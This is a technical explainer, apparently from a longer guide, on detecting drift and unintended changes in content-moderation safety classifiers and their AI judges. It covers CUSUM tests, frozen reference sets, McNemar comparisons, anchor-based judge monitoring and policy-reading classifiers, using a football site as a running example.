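Daily figures fluctuate, so a small but lasting increase is easy to miss. A cumulative-sum test (CUSUM) adds up the evidence from one item to the next. Suppose the football site normally blocks 5% of comments and wants to know if the rate has risen to 10%. It keeps a running total S, which starts at 0, and updates it after every comment:

- After a blocked comment, add ln(0.10 ÷ 0.05) = 0.693.
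- After an allowed comment, add ln(0.90 ÷ 0.95) = −0.054.
- If S falls below 0, reset it to 0.
- If S reaches a limit h, raise an alarm.

While the site blocks 5% of comments, S falls by an average of 0.017 per comment and stays near zero. If the site starts blocking 10%, S rises by an average of 0.021 per comment, so with the alarm limit h set to 5, the alarm comes after roughly 240 comments. A higher limit reduces false alarms but delays real ones. The test reacts much more slowly to smaller increases, because S rises on average only if the site blocks more than 7.2% of comments.

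Which shifts CUSUM detects depends on what the company counts. A count of blocked comments responds to a base-rate shift or to any input shift that raises scores, but not to coded insults that the classifier allows. A count of mistakes on newly labeled comments can also respond to concept drift, but someone has to label the comments.

### What unlabeled content cannot reveal

A test that uses only incoming content and the classifier's scores cannot detect a change in the correct labels alone. Because the classifier is fixed, its scores depend only on the content. If P(y|x) changes while P(x) stays the same, the test receives data from the same distribution before and after the change, so it is exactly as likely to raise an alarm as it would be if nothing had changed.

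Justen and colleagues give two examples from comment moderation: new hate-speech regulations, and a manager's decision to restrict fewer comments. In both cases, readers could keep writing the same comments, and every graph on the monitoring page would stay flat.

Concept drift often comes with input shift. When a harmless word becomes a slur, people start using it more often and alongside different words. A distance measure might detect this change, but a harmless news story could affect the measure in the same way, so someone has to read the comments to tell the two apart.

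| Method | Input shift | Base-rate shift | Concept drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between old and new content | Yes, if large | Only if overall wording changes | No |
| Base rate from the flag rate | No, and it can distort the estimate | Yes, if error rates hold | No |
| CUSUM on blocked items | Only if the block rate rises | Yes | No |
| CUSUM on errors in newly labeled random items | Only if errors increase | Only if errors increase | Yes |

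Even labeling a random sample of comments may be slow to reveal concept drift. Suppose joking threats make up 1% of comments and the correct label for all of them changes. In a random sample of 1,000 comments, the classifier's errors might rise from 50 to 60, which is well within chance variation. A company that changed the rule itself knows to label a few hundred joking threats and will see the problem immediately, but it won't know which comments to check if the drift came from users changing the meaning of a word.

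### DriftGuard

*DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines five kinds of monitors and updates a toxicity classifier when any of them raises an alarm. The paper tests the system on two shifts. In the first, a classifier trained on earlier comments from the Civil Comments dataset judged comments from 2017. In the second, a classifier trained on Jigsaw's toxic comments judged DynaHate, a collection of hate speech that people wrote to fool classifiers.

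The uncertainty monitor uses entropy, which for a comment with toxicity score p is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). Entropy is 1 at p = 0.5 and about 0.08 at p = 0.99. The table below gives each monitor's main measure, with alarms in bold.

| Monitor | Measure | Limit | Civil Comments | DynaHate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global distance | Jensen–Shannon distance | 0.30 | 0.0775 | 0.2796 |
| Identity attacks | Change in their share of comments | 0.005 | **+0.0325** | Not available |
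| Uncertainty | Change in average entropy | 0.03 | +0.0065 | **+0.2188** |
| Toxic risk | Change in average score | 0.03 | −0.0007 | **+0.1409** |
| Miss risk | Change in the share of comments that are toxic but allowed | 0.005 | **+0.0123** | **+0.1311** |

Xin and colleagues conclude that a company should not rely on global distance alone. Their results support this, since attacks on identity groups rose by 3.25 percentage points on Civil Comments while the distance stayed far below its limit of 0.30. The distance stayed below the limit even on DynaHate, which comes from a different source, so the limit was probably too high.

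The only two monitors that raised an alarm on Civil Comments relied on labels. The identity monitor used annotations that came with the dataset, and the miss-risk monitor used the true toxicity labels. None of the monitors that a company could have computed from the text and the classifier alone raised an alarm. Xin and colleagues suggest that a live system could substitute delayed reviews or signs such as disagreement between models, but they did not test these substitutes.

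The published results include no false-alarm rate either. The system uses seven limits, because two of the monitors have two measures each. If each measure had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, there would be at least one false alarm about 30% of the time.

After an alarm, the system retrains the classifier on 800 labeled examples. Most are toxic comments that it was likely to miss, and the rest are harmless comments with high scores and comments near the threshold. On Civil Comments, recall rose from 0.8453 to 0.8777. The gain on DynaHate was larger, from 0.7107 to 0.8523. The paper doesn't give false-positive rates, but they follow from its figures for accuracy, recall and missed toxic comments. Per 1,000 comments:

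| | Civil Comments, before | Civil Comments, after | DynaHate, before | DynaHate, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments missed | 77 | 61 | 159 | 81 |
| Harmless comments blocked | 108 | 106 | 284 | 318 |
| False-positive rate | 21.5% | 21.1% | 63% | 71% |

On Civil Comments the update caught more toxic comments without blocking more harmless ones. On DynaHate the classifier was already blocking most harmless comments, and the update made it block even more. A classifier that blocks 71% of harmless comments would be useless on an ordinary website.

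Some of the recall gain on DynaHate probably came from a new threshold. Xin and colleagues set thresholds to reach a recall of 0.85 where possible, using the original data for the old classifier and the new data for the updated one. Resetting the old classifier's threshold on the new data would have shown how much the retraining contributed.

They also report that their selection of examples beat a random, balanced selection of the same size. That comparison is doubtful because the figures for the random selection are inconsistent. About half of the Civil Comments test set is toxic, so a recall of 0.8501 implies that missed toxic comments make up 7.5% of the set, not the published 4.99%.

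In the DynaHate test, the original labels marked toxic comments, while the new ones marked hate speech, which is a different category. Retraining on the new labels therefore changed what the classifier was supposed to detect as well as how well it detected it. A company that automatically retrains on whatever labels are available could change its definition of harm in the same way.

### Regime-Conditional Verification

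Sandoval and Topcu built a system that estimates whether each verdict of a safety classifier agrees with a company's written policy. It leaves the classifier unchanged and reads its internal activity with two probes, similar to the one Anthropic uses to screen exchanges with Claude. One probe checks "safe" verdicts for missed harm, and the other checks "unsafe" verdicts for harmless content that was blocked. The system reverses any verdict that a probe rates as more likely wrong than right.

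The system also uses the same estimates to monitor drift without new labels. For each kind of verdict, it counts how often the estimated probability of being correct falls below 0.5 and below 0.95, and runs a CUSUM test on each count. This can reveal missed harm that a count of blocked items would not, as long as the probe's estimates are lower when the classifier makes a mistake.

In the main test, the researchers kept ten categories of harm out of the probes' training. They then added one category at a time to recorded traffic, increasing its share steadily from zero to 30% over 19,000 items. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, ten per category, at a median share of 11.5%. By then, about 7,300 items had arrived since the increase began, roughly 420 of them from the new category.

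This is a good detection rate, but a new kind of abuse would seldom make up more than a tenth of a real site's traffic. The monitor also raised 14 false alarms in 90 runs with no added category. A simpler method compared the classifier's scores before and after, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. It detected all 100 shifts at a median share of 13.4%, with no false alarms. A company that only wants an alarm might reasonably choose the simpler method.

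The probes are more useful for repairs. After an alarm, the company labels 300 items from current traffic and retrains the probes. It accepts the update if, on a separate test set of 300 labeled items, recall is no more than five percentage points below the previous standard and the false-positive rate is no more than five points above it. If the update fails, the company labels more items, up to 1,200 in addition to the test set. In a separate experiment, this process repaired 79 of 100 episodes without retraining the classifier, and it used a median of 600 labels across all the episodes.

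A system counts as "repaired" here if it met the standard, whether or not the update improved it. Recall improved in 44 of the 79 cases, stayed the same in 27 and fell in eight. The median gain was 1.4 points, while individual recall measurements had a standard error of three to seven points. In some episodes, the old probes may already have met the standard.

The acceptance rule could also let the boundary move a little further with each repair, because the recall after an accepted repair becomes the standard for the next one. If recall starts at 80% and each repair loses the permitted five points, recall will be 60% after four repairs, even though every repair passed. Comparing each repair with the original recall as well would prevent this.

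Each repair also changes what the monitor treats as normal, because the added category becomes part of the reference traffic. Sandoval and Topcu ran five sequences of shifts, and in the longest one, more than half of the reference traffic eventually came from added categories. In two of the sequences, the last new category raised no alarm. Because nobody labels traffic without an alarm, they could not tell whether that category had done any harm.

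### If the judge changes

The labels in these experiments came from an AI judge, GPT-5-Nano, which applied the written policy to each item. Sandoval and Topcu stored its labels and reused them throughout, so they did not test what happens when the judge changes. In practice, a company might switch to a newer model because it is cheaper or because the vendor has withdrawn the old one. Suppose the new judge is stricter:

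1. The monitor raises no alarm, because the traffic, the classifier and the probes are all the same as before.
2. When an unrelated shift later triggers an alarm, the new judge labels the 300 items, and the probes learn its stricter standard.
3. The acceptance test compares recall under the new judge with a standard measured under the old one. The update may pass even though the boundary has moved, or fail even though the system works as well as before.

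The company would record a routine repair, and some harmless items would start being blocked without any change to the policy. The effect could be large, since Dobi and colleagues found that recall varied by more than ten percentage points between AI models labeling the same material. Pinterest therefore keeps the same model version where it can, and tests any new one against labels from its policy experts.

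Before replacing a judge, a company can have the old and new judges label the same stored items and ask someone responsible for the policy to review the differences. This wouldn't reveal mistakes that both judges make, and the probes would learn those mistakes too.

Sandoval and Topcu provide some evidence of that risk by comparing the corrected verdicts with human labels. The corrections improved agreement with people in four of six combinations of classifier and dataset. But for the WildGuard classifier on the WildGuardMix dataset, agreement with the judge rose from 93.2% to 94.5% while agreement with people fell from 98.7% to 95.7%. WildGuard had trained on some of these items, which probably inflated its original agreement with people. Even so, a company that measured only agreement with the judge would have counted the change as an improvement.

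## Frozen reference sets

A classifier's test results depend on the items, their labels and whatever scores the items. If a company keeps the items and labels fixed, any change in the results must come from the scoring. The company can't conclude this from live traffic, where a site may block more comments because its classifier has become stricter or because its users have become ruder.

A new threshold, an edited prompt or a different way of handling emoji can change a classifier's results on a reference set even if the model stays the same. So can chance, if the classifier is a large language model. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, ran an unchanged model twice on about 25,000 benchmark questions, and 1.3% of its answers switched between right and wrong. Changing hardware or software in ways that should have made no difference switched up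 to 2.8% of answers, because of tiny rounding errors. A few of such a classifier's results on a reference set will therefore change even if nobody alters the setup.

### Choosing the items

A reference set needs some clear cases, such as an explicit death threat and an ordinary match report, because a safety team must know at once if a new version allows an explicit threat. Such cases rarely flip, though, so they are of little use for detecting small shifts. Kübler and colleagues recommend removing items that are unlikely to flip. On one large benchmark, doing so cut the number of questions by almost half and kept 86–89% of the flips that two compressed versions of a model produced.

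Most of the set should be borderline cases. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) argues that the most informative test items are those a model passes about half the time. Its test sets, one of which covers refusing harmful requests, include only items that at least one of nine reference models passed between 20% and 80% of the time.

Each rule in the guidelines needs its own borderline cases, since a new version of the classifier can become more lenient about threats and stricter about insults. Each rule also needs enough cases to detect a shift. If a rule has 50, the classifier's decision must change on at least six, all in the same direction, for the shift to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

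Labelers' disputes, appeals and the edge cases discussed in the guidelines are good sources of borderline cases. The classifier's own mistakes are a riskier source. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found that image benchmarks selected for being hard for models contain many wrong labels. On one of them, about half of the best model's apparent errors were on mislabeled images. Comments that the old version only just blocked are also a poor choice on their own, because they can only change from blocked to allowed, so even random changes would look like growing leniency.

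Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) wrote test items more systematically for *HateCheck*. They interviewed 21 employees of 16 organizations that deal with online hate, reviewed earlier research, and chose 29 functional tests, each covering one thing a hate-speech classifier should be able to do. Eighteen tests cover hateful text, such as threats, slurs and deliberate misspellings, and the other 11 cover harmless text that resembles hate. Each harmless case differs as little as possible from a hateful one, as "I love immigrants" does from "I hate immigrants".

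Testing each type of statement separately makes it easier to see where a classifier's boundary lies. The Perspective API caught all the direct threats in HateCheck, but it correctly allowed only 3.8% of statements that reject hate, such as "No immigrant deserves to die". Comparing classifiers by a single overall score can also be misleading. *Baszta* (Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski, 2026) compares its Polish safety classifier with a rival, Sójka, on a Polish version of HateCheck. Sójka had the higher F1 (0.767 against 0.644), but it flagged 66.1% of the harmless cases, compared with 33.4% for the paper's own classifier.

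Some functional tests don't work in every language. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which covers ten languages, dropped the tests for reclaimed slurs and for harmless words that look like slurs, because most of the languages had no direct equivalents. Refusal classifiers need different tests from hate speech classifiers. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) used XSTest, which checks whether a system rejects harmless prompts because they contain alarming words.

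HateCheck contains only clear cases. Röttger and colleagues left out humor because whether a joke is hateful depends on a value judgment. They had five people label each of 3,901 cases, then removed 22 on which fewer than four agreed with the intended label, along with 151 others from the same templates. A company's reference set has to include such contested cases because its policy has to settle them. Someone with authority over the policy should rule on each one.

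The company should store the ruling on each reference item with the item itself, along with the reason for the ruling, the rule it depends on and the version of the guidelines used. It should also keep these items out of training, which is difficult.

### Comparing two versions

Suppose the football site's reference set has 500 borderline items, and the old version of its classifier blocks 250 of them. A new version allows 30 of those 250 and blocks 12 items that the old version allowed, so it blocks 232 in total. The drop could be a real shift or an accident of retraining.

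McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, ignores the 458 items on which the versions agree. If neither version is more lenient, each of the 42 flips is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. With b items newly allowed and c newly blocked, the test statistic is:

**(b − c)² ÷ (b + c) = (30 − 12)² ÷ 42 = 324 ÷ 42 ≈ 7.7**

A value this large would occur by chance about 0.6% of the time. An exact calculation for 42 coin tosses gives about 0.8%. Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided version of the exact test because they only want to know whether a model has become worse. A company that wants a stable definition of harm should use the two-sided version, because a change in either direction matters.

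If the 500 items are typical of borderline comments, the new version allows about 3.6 percentage points more of them, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.1 to 6.1 points. On a site that receives 10,000 borderline comments a month, about 360 more would stay up each month. The estimate doesn't apply to clear threats or to kinds of comments missing from the set.

Both versions judge the same items, so neither can get a harder sample than the other. Comparing the totals of 250 and 232 as if they came from two unrelated samples would allow for that difference in difficulty. It would give p ≈ 0.25, and the site would probably dismiss the difference between the totals.

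Total accuracy could miss the shift entirely. Suppose half of the items are labeled harmful and the flips divide like this:

| | Labeled harmful | Labeled harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly allowed | 15 new mistakes | 15 corrections | 30 |
| Newly blocked | 6 corrections | 6 new mistakes | 12 |

The new version makes 21 new mistakes and corrects 21 old ones, so its accuracy is unchanged. But if the old version had a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 20%, the new version's rates are 76.4% and 16.4%, so the site has become more lenient toward both harmful and harmless comments.

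The same comparison is worth making for each rule, because 15 newly allowed threats and 15 newly blocked insults would cancel out in the pooled test. But a company that tests 20 rules at the 5% level should expect about one false alarm. Kübler and colleagues faced this problem with several benchmarks. Alongside a pooled test, they took the benchmark with the clearest decline and simulated how often chance would produce a decline as large.

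McNemar's test also assumes that the items are independent. If 20 of the newly allowed comments are the same joke with different referees' names, they amount to one piece of evidence. HateCheck produced most of its cases from 460 templates, so a company using it should count the affected templates as well as the affected cases.

When a classifier's answers vary from run to run, scoring each item once isn't enough. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked two versions of a small Llama model the same exam questions ten times each. A single run of each version missed 179 of the 425 questions on which the model had reliably changed. Of the 329 changes the single runs showed, 83 were noise. Three runs per question would have been enough for fairly high reliability (0.90), and that many runs is practical for a set of 500 items.

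### An AI judge that changes without notice

A company can score the whole reference set before each of its own releases, but if it relies on another company's model, it may not know when to score the set again. This is a particular problem when that model is the judge whose labels the company uses to check its own classifier.

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, proposes a way to tell whether a product has become worse or the AI judge that rates it has changed. A main monitor watches the product's ratings for a decline. A second monitor watches the judge, using items called anchors that people labeled before monitoring began:

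1. After every fifth item of ordinary traffic, the current judge rescores one anchor, chosen at random from 200.
2. The monitor calculates the gap between the judge's score y and the human score h, both on a scale from 0 to 1: **g = (y − h + 1) ÷ 2**. A gap of 0.5 means they agree, and a lower one means the judge was harsher.
3. It compares g with q, the average gap for the original judge across all the anchors. The judge doesn't have to agree with people, as long as the average gap stays the same.

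The monitor then makes a series of imaginary bets that the judge has changed. It starts with a wealth of 1. For a bet that the judge has become harsher, each rescored anchor changes the wealth as follows:

**new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ × (q − g))**

The stake λ can depend only on earlier gaps. A separate bet that the judge has become more lenient uses g − q instead. Suppose q is 0.50, a harsher judge produces a gap of 0.45 every time, and λ is 1. Each anchor then multiplies the wealth by 1.05, and the wealth passes 100 after 95 anchors, or 475 items of traffic. Real gaps vary, so the wealth rises and falls.

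If the judge has not changed, the expected multiplier is 1, which makes the bet a fair game. By Ville's inequality, a player who starts a fair game with 1 and can't go into debt has at most a 1-in-100 chance of ever reaching 100. In one test, the judge gives each item five ratings, and there are two bets for each rating, or ten in total. The monitor raises an alarm when any bet reaches 100, so the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 10 × 1/100 = 10%. This limit holds no matter how long the monitor runs or how often someone checks it.

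The last step combines the two monitors, using a waiting period of W items:

- If neither monitor raises an alarm, the verdict is "none".
- If the anchor alarm comes before the product alarm, or at most W items after it, the verdict is "judge".
- If the product alarm comes and no anchor alarm follows within W items, the verdict is "system", meaning the product.

In one run, the judge became stricter at item 300. The anchor alarm went off at item 735, before a misleading product alarm at item 1,098, so the change was attributed to the judge.

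The method works because a change in the product can't affect the anchors, so the probability of wrongly blaming the judge for such a change is at most 10%. There is no such limit on wrongly blaming the product for a change in the judge. That error happens when the product alarm comes first and the anchor alarm is too slow. To reduce it, a company needs enough anchors and has to rescore them often.

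### How well the anchors worked

Li tested the method on ratings of AI assistants' replies and on ratings of summaries, with 60 runs for each condition. In one test, a different Gemini model replaced the original judge. In the other, the same judge received a stricter prompt, and in half of those runs the product also became worse.

| | Assistants' replies | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| New judge model detected | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
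| Stricter prompt attributed to the judge (W = 300) | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| False alarms from the anchor monitor when nothing changed | 3% | 3% |
| False alarms from a rolling z-test when nothing changed | 75% | 67% |

The rolling z-test, which Li describes as the usual industry practice, compares the latest anchors with the baseline at the 5% level. It repeats the comparison after every new anchor, so it has many chances to raise a false alarm.

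The perfect score for the new judge model is less impressive than it looks. The new judge was more lenient on most ratings and the main monitor reacts only to falling scores, so there was little risk of wrongly blaming the product. Another comparison in the paper gives the detection rate as 97%, which suggests that two of the 60 alarms came before the judge changed. With 50 anchors, rescored after every 20 items, the method detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs.

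The stricter prompt was a harder test because it lowered the ratings and could trigger the product alarm. With a waiting period of 50 items, the method attributed the change to the product in 29 of 120 runs. Extending the period to 300 items reduced this to 10 runs. But under the rule, "judge" is the correct verdict even when the product has also become worse. Li reasons that a changed judge can't be trusted to assess the product. A company would still have to test the product again after dealing with the judge.

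Every simulated change came after only 300 items. Because the stake depends on the average of all earlier gaps, after a year without a change the stake would probably be close to zero and slow to grow. Restarting the bets periodically would help, but each restart adds another 10% risk of a false alarm.

The 10% limit also depends on knowing the original judge's average gap exactly. Li could calculate it from stored scores. A live judge whose scores vary slightly from run to run would leave a small error in the baseline, and a monitor that runs long enough could eventually flag that error as a change. Scoring every anchor several times at the start would reduce this risk.

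### From ratings to harm labels

The mathematics also works for harm labels, because it needs only scores between 0 and 1. With yes-or-no labels, the gap is 0 when the judge clears an item that people marked harmful, 0.5 when the judge and people agree, and 1 when the judge flags an item that people marked harmless. On the football site, the safety classifier would take the place of the product, and the AI model that checks its decisions would be the judge. With only one label per item, there are two bets, so the alarm limit falls from 100 to 20.

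The detection rates don't apply to moderation, because the stricter prompt lowered most of the ratings, whereas a change in how a judge labels harm may affect only one rule. Suppose the site has 200 anchors, 20 for each of ten rules, and a new judge clears ten joking threats that its predecessor flagged. The average gap falls by 0.25 among that rule's anchors, but by only 0.025 across all 200. Li pools all the anchors and acknowledges that this makes local changes harder to detect. Separate bets for each rule would be better for moderation, even though the alarm limit would rise to 200.

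The average gap can also hide changes that cancel out, so a company should rescore all the anchors at regular intervals and compare the scores item by item. It has to hide repeated items from human labelers, who might remember their earlier answers, but it can do this rescoring openly.

Developers who use another company's safety classifier can detect an unannounced update by running the same frozen reference examples through it repeatedly and checking whether the outputs change. Researchers have proposed a similar control set for toxicity benchmarks.

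### Outdated definitions and ageing language

A frozen set preserves the definition of harm that applied when people labeled it. If the policy has changed since then, scoring against the old labels will count some correct decisions as mistakes. Before testing the new classifier, a company can avoid this by listing the items that the policy revision should affect.

Suppose the football site had decided to exempt joking threats and had listed 40 reference items that the old version blocked and the new one should allow. Of the 30 newly allowed items, 28 are on the list, so the site intended those changes. The other 12 items on the list are still blocked, so the revision has only partly taken effect.

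Among items outside the site's list of intended changes, the new version allows 2 that the old version blocked and blocks 12 that it allowed. McNemar's statistic for these 14 items is (12 − 2)² ÷ 14 = 7.1, and the exact test gives p ≈ 0.013. The classifier looked more lenient overall, but it became stricter on the items the site had not meant to change. The site can use the frozen set to separate intended from unintended changes, provided it writes the list before seeing the results.

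This doesn't help when users change the meaning of a word, because nobody revises the policy when that happens. Li acknowledges that if the standard changes, the anchors will still show a disagreement, but the judge may not be the cause. The policy team should reread the set periodically. When it changes a label, it should keep the old one so that it can repeat earlier comparisons.

Old items also become less representative of what people write. Di Bonaventura and colleagues ranked 20 language models on HateCheck and three other fixed hate-speech benchmarks, then compared those rankings with the models' ranking on Reddit posts from successive years. The correlations ranged from −0.28 to −0.15, and all of the 90% confidence intervals included zero. The study therefore gives no reason to treat a good result on a fixed benchmark as evidence of good performance on current language, though it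 doesn't show that a good result predicts poor performance either.

A reference set tests only whether a new version of the classifier labels old insults as the previous version did. Both versions may miss new insults, so the company still needs labeled samples of current traffic to measure recall on them.

Reference sets can also become too easy. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a study of 60 benchmarks, 29 of which had largely stopped distinguishing between the leading models. If the football site's borderline items all become easy for its newer classifiers, flips will become rare and the boundary will look stable, even if it is moving among the comments that are difficult today. The site can check for this by counting how many items still score near the threshold.

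### Wrong labels

Even widely used test sets contain mistakes. *BigO(Bench)* (2025) cites estimates that an average of at least 3.3% of labels are wrong across ten popular test sets, and that 6.49% of questions are faulty in MMLU, a general-knowledge test for language models. Such errors can change conclusions. *RePOPE* (2025) corrected the labels in a test of whether models report objects that aren't in a picture, and some of the models with the best F1 scores fell to the bottom of the ranking.

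Wrong labels matter less when a company compares two versions of a classifier on the same items. If the new version allows 30 items that the old one blocked and blocks 12 that the old one allowed, the company can count those changes without using labels. It needs labels only to decide which changes are mistakes, and experts can review those 42 items without knowing which version made which decision. The set can also include items the policy team hasn't settled, because the company can still see whether the decisions on them changed.

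Correcting labels can also change a classifier's measured accuracy. When *Hard or Mislabeled?* added corrected answers to one image benchmark while still accepting the original ones, the best model's accuracy rose from 62.5% to 70.5%, although the model had not changed. Under stricter scoring, which rejected wrong original answers and left out images with no valid answer, accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%. A company that scores its old classifier with the old labels and its new one with corrected labels could mistake the effect of the corrections for progress, so it has to rescore both versions with the same labels.

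### Leaks into training

If reference items enter the training data, the classifier can memorize their labels. Its results on the reference set will then look stable even if its decisions about similar items have changed.

Górski and colleagues had planned to test their classifier on PL-Guard, a carefully labeled Polish safety benchmark, but an audit found 899 of its 900 test items in their training data. The training data also included 765 of the 900 items from an adversarial version of the benchmark. The sources were listed under names that identified them as test data, but nobody noticed until the audit.

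The classifier had an F1 of 0.997 for detecting unsafe text on PL-Guard and flagged only 1% of safe text. On PolyGuard-PL, which was not in the training data, its F1 was 0.562 and it flagged 35.7% of safe text. Memorization explains only part of this gap, because PolyGuard-PL is machine-translated and uses different categories. Górski and colleagues rightly excluded the PL-Guard results from their claims about new text.

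Their audit looked for exact matches, ignoring capitalization and spacing, and they acknowledge that it could miss near-duplicates. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) describes a stricter method. It groups related items, such as a prompt and its rewrite, and assigns each whole group to either training or testing. It also groups items with a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.8. Jaccard similarity is the number of features two texts share, divided by the number that appear in either.

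That limit may be too high for short comments. "Somebody ought to slap that referee" and "Somebody ought to slap the referee" share five of their seven distinct words, for a similarity of 0.71, so a check based on single words would treat them as unrelated. A company can search for such pairs with a lower limit and have someone read the matches. It can also write fresh paraphrases of its reference items. If a new version classifies the originals as before but changes its decision on many of the paraphrases, the originals have probably leaked.

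A reference set can also influence a classifier without entering its training data. If engineers train 20 versions and release the one with the best result on the reference set, that result will overstate the version's performance. Górski and colleagues warn that their main benchmark results have this bias because they used the same benchmark to select their model. A company should choose between candidates on a separate set and use the reference set only for the final check.

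### Replacing a set with overlap

A company eventually has to replace items that have leaked, aged or become too easy. Exam boards can't use the same questions every year either, but a score of 70 on an easier exam doesn't mean the same as a score of 70 on a harder one. Adjusting scores to make them comparable is called equating, and it requires the two exams to have something in common. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) explains that this can be a group of questions that appear on both or a group of people who take both.

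For a safety classifier, the versions are the people taking the exam. When the football site introduces a new set of 500 items, it should score both sets with both the old and the new version:

| Items blocked | Old set | New set |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 250 of 500 (50%) | 220 of 500 (44%) |
| New version | 232 of 500 (46.4%) | 200 of 500 (40%) |

Without the overlap, the site would have only the old version's 50% on the old set and the new version's 40% on the new one, and it might conclude that the classifier had become ten points more lenient. The full table shows that about four of those ten points come from the change of version and about six from the choice of items.

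*Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) describes how Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, replaced the tests on its public leaderboard without linking the new edition to the old one, so scores from the two were no longer comparable. The paper suggests linking them through a benchmark that appears partly in both editions.

Two versions are enough to estimate the average difference between the sets, but not to check whether it is the same for strict and lenient classifiers. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examines a similar link between two editions of a test by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Seven models had scores on both. On a logarithmic scale, differences between models were about 21% larger in the new edition, so subtracting a constant would not have made the scores comparable. Costa estimates that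 detecting a 10% difference of this kind would require about 23 to 31 models.

A company is unlikely to have that many versions, but it can keep its old ones working and score both sets with all of them. Versions that differ widely in strictness are the most useful, since several almost identical ones would add little. A vendor may withdraw old versions of its model, so a company that depends on them has to score the new set before then.

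Wang and colleagues use a fixed panel for the same purpose. Their nine reference models answer each new item, and the results determine its difficulty on the existing scale, so they can add items without recalculating the difficulty of the old ones. But the method assumes a single scale describes all the items in a category. A classifier that becomes stricter about insults and more lenient about threats doesn't fit on one scale, so a moderation team would need a separate scale for each rule.

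If a company compares each version only with the one before, small shifts can add up unnoticed, as they could with repeated repairs to the probes. If every new set keeps some of the original items, the company can compare each version directly with the first. The company should replace these items only if they leak or lose their meaning, and check them against the training data before every release.

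## Classifiers that read the policy at run time

A company can avoid retraining for every rule change by giving the classifier its policy together with each item. A model used this way is a policy-reading classifier. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) builds the model's input from three parts:

**input = instruction + policy + content**

The model outputs the probability that the content violates the policy. If the football site wants to allow jokes about slapping referees, it adds a sentence to its policy document, and the model applies the new rule to the next comment. Nobody has to relabel old comments or collect the few hundred new labels needed to retrain probes on a fixed classifier.

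Unlike a conventional classifier, a language model can take the policy as input, but it has also learned from training what people usually consider harmful. If it relies on what it learned instead of the policy, editing the policy will have little effect on its classifications.

### Training a model to follow a policy

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents a model that anyone can download in two sizes. The developer supplies a policy and an item, and the model reasons about them in writing before giving a decision. It is the public counterpart to an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which OpenAI trained by having it label content under a policy and rewarding it when its labels matched those of human experts. The company says it can now change a policy in production faster than it could retrain a classifier. OpenAI often launches a new model with strict policies and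 adjusts them as it learns more about the risks.

This approach is slow and takes a lot of computing power. In some launches, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of all computing. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI therefore uses small conventional classifiers to find relevant content, and Safety Reasoner reviews only what they find. If the small classifier misses an item, Safety Reasoner doesn't check it against the written policy, so editing the policy can't correct that mistake.

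OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which the models judged each item under several policies at once. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the expert labels for every policy. The larger model was correct on 46.3% of items and the smaller one on 43.6%, compared with 32.5% for the general model the larger one was built on. This strict scoring makes the models look worse than they are, because a model that judged each of ten policies correctly 93% of the time would get all ten right only 48% of the time, if its mistakes were independent. But OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better.

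Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025), in *DynaGuard*, trained smaller models to follow many kinds of rules, most of them unrelated to safety:

1. People wrote about 500 rules, such as a ban on giving discounts, and language models expanded them to 5,000.
2. The researchers combined the rules into 40,000 policies, with a median of three rules each.
3. Language models wrote a chatbot conversation for each policy.
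4. GPT-4o checked the conversation against one rule at a time. If the chatbot broke any rule, the conversation counted as a violation.
5. The researchers trained Qwen3 models on 40,000 of these examples and 40,000 from ordinary safety datasets, then used reinforcement learning on another 11,000.

DynaGuard-8B had an F1 of 73.1 out of 100 on 543 test conversations with new rules. LlamaGuard 3, which Meta trained on a fixed list of harms, scored 13.1 on the same conversations, although it averaged 72.1 on ordinary safety tests. The variety of policies in training seems to matter a lot. When Hoover and colleagues trained a smaller model on safety data alone, it scored 33.3 on the new rules, compared with 75.4 after training on the varied policies alone.

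Several companies released similar models in 2026. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety* (2026) describes a model that lets developers supply their own definitions in place of a standard list of harms. Zentropi's *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (2026) introduces a successor to CoPE that answers many policy questions in one pass. *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) reports that Musubi's PolicyLM-1.7B scores content from 0 to 1 in several categories and is fast enough for live chat.

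### Removing the violated rule

A model can do well on a policy test without reading the policy closely. If most violations also look wrong in some general way, it can often guess the answer from the content. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, May 2026) tested for this by taking items that violated a policy and deleting only the rules each item violated, which changed the correct answer to "safe".

| Model | F1 with the full policy | Switched to "safe" after the deletion |
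|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26.9 | 64% |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 55.1 | 82% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 56.6 | 36% |

DynaGuard-8B and the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B had almost the same F1, so they would look equally good on an ordinary test. Yet DynaGuard-8B failed to switch its verdict in almost two-thirds of cases, even though none of the remaining rules forbade the content. The result for the basic Qwen3-4B is harder to interpret because its low F1 suggests that it flagged very little to begin with, which leaves few verdicts to switch.

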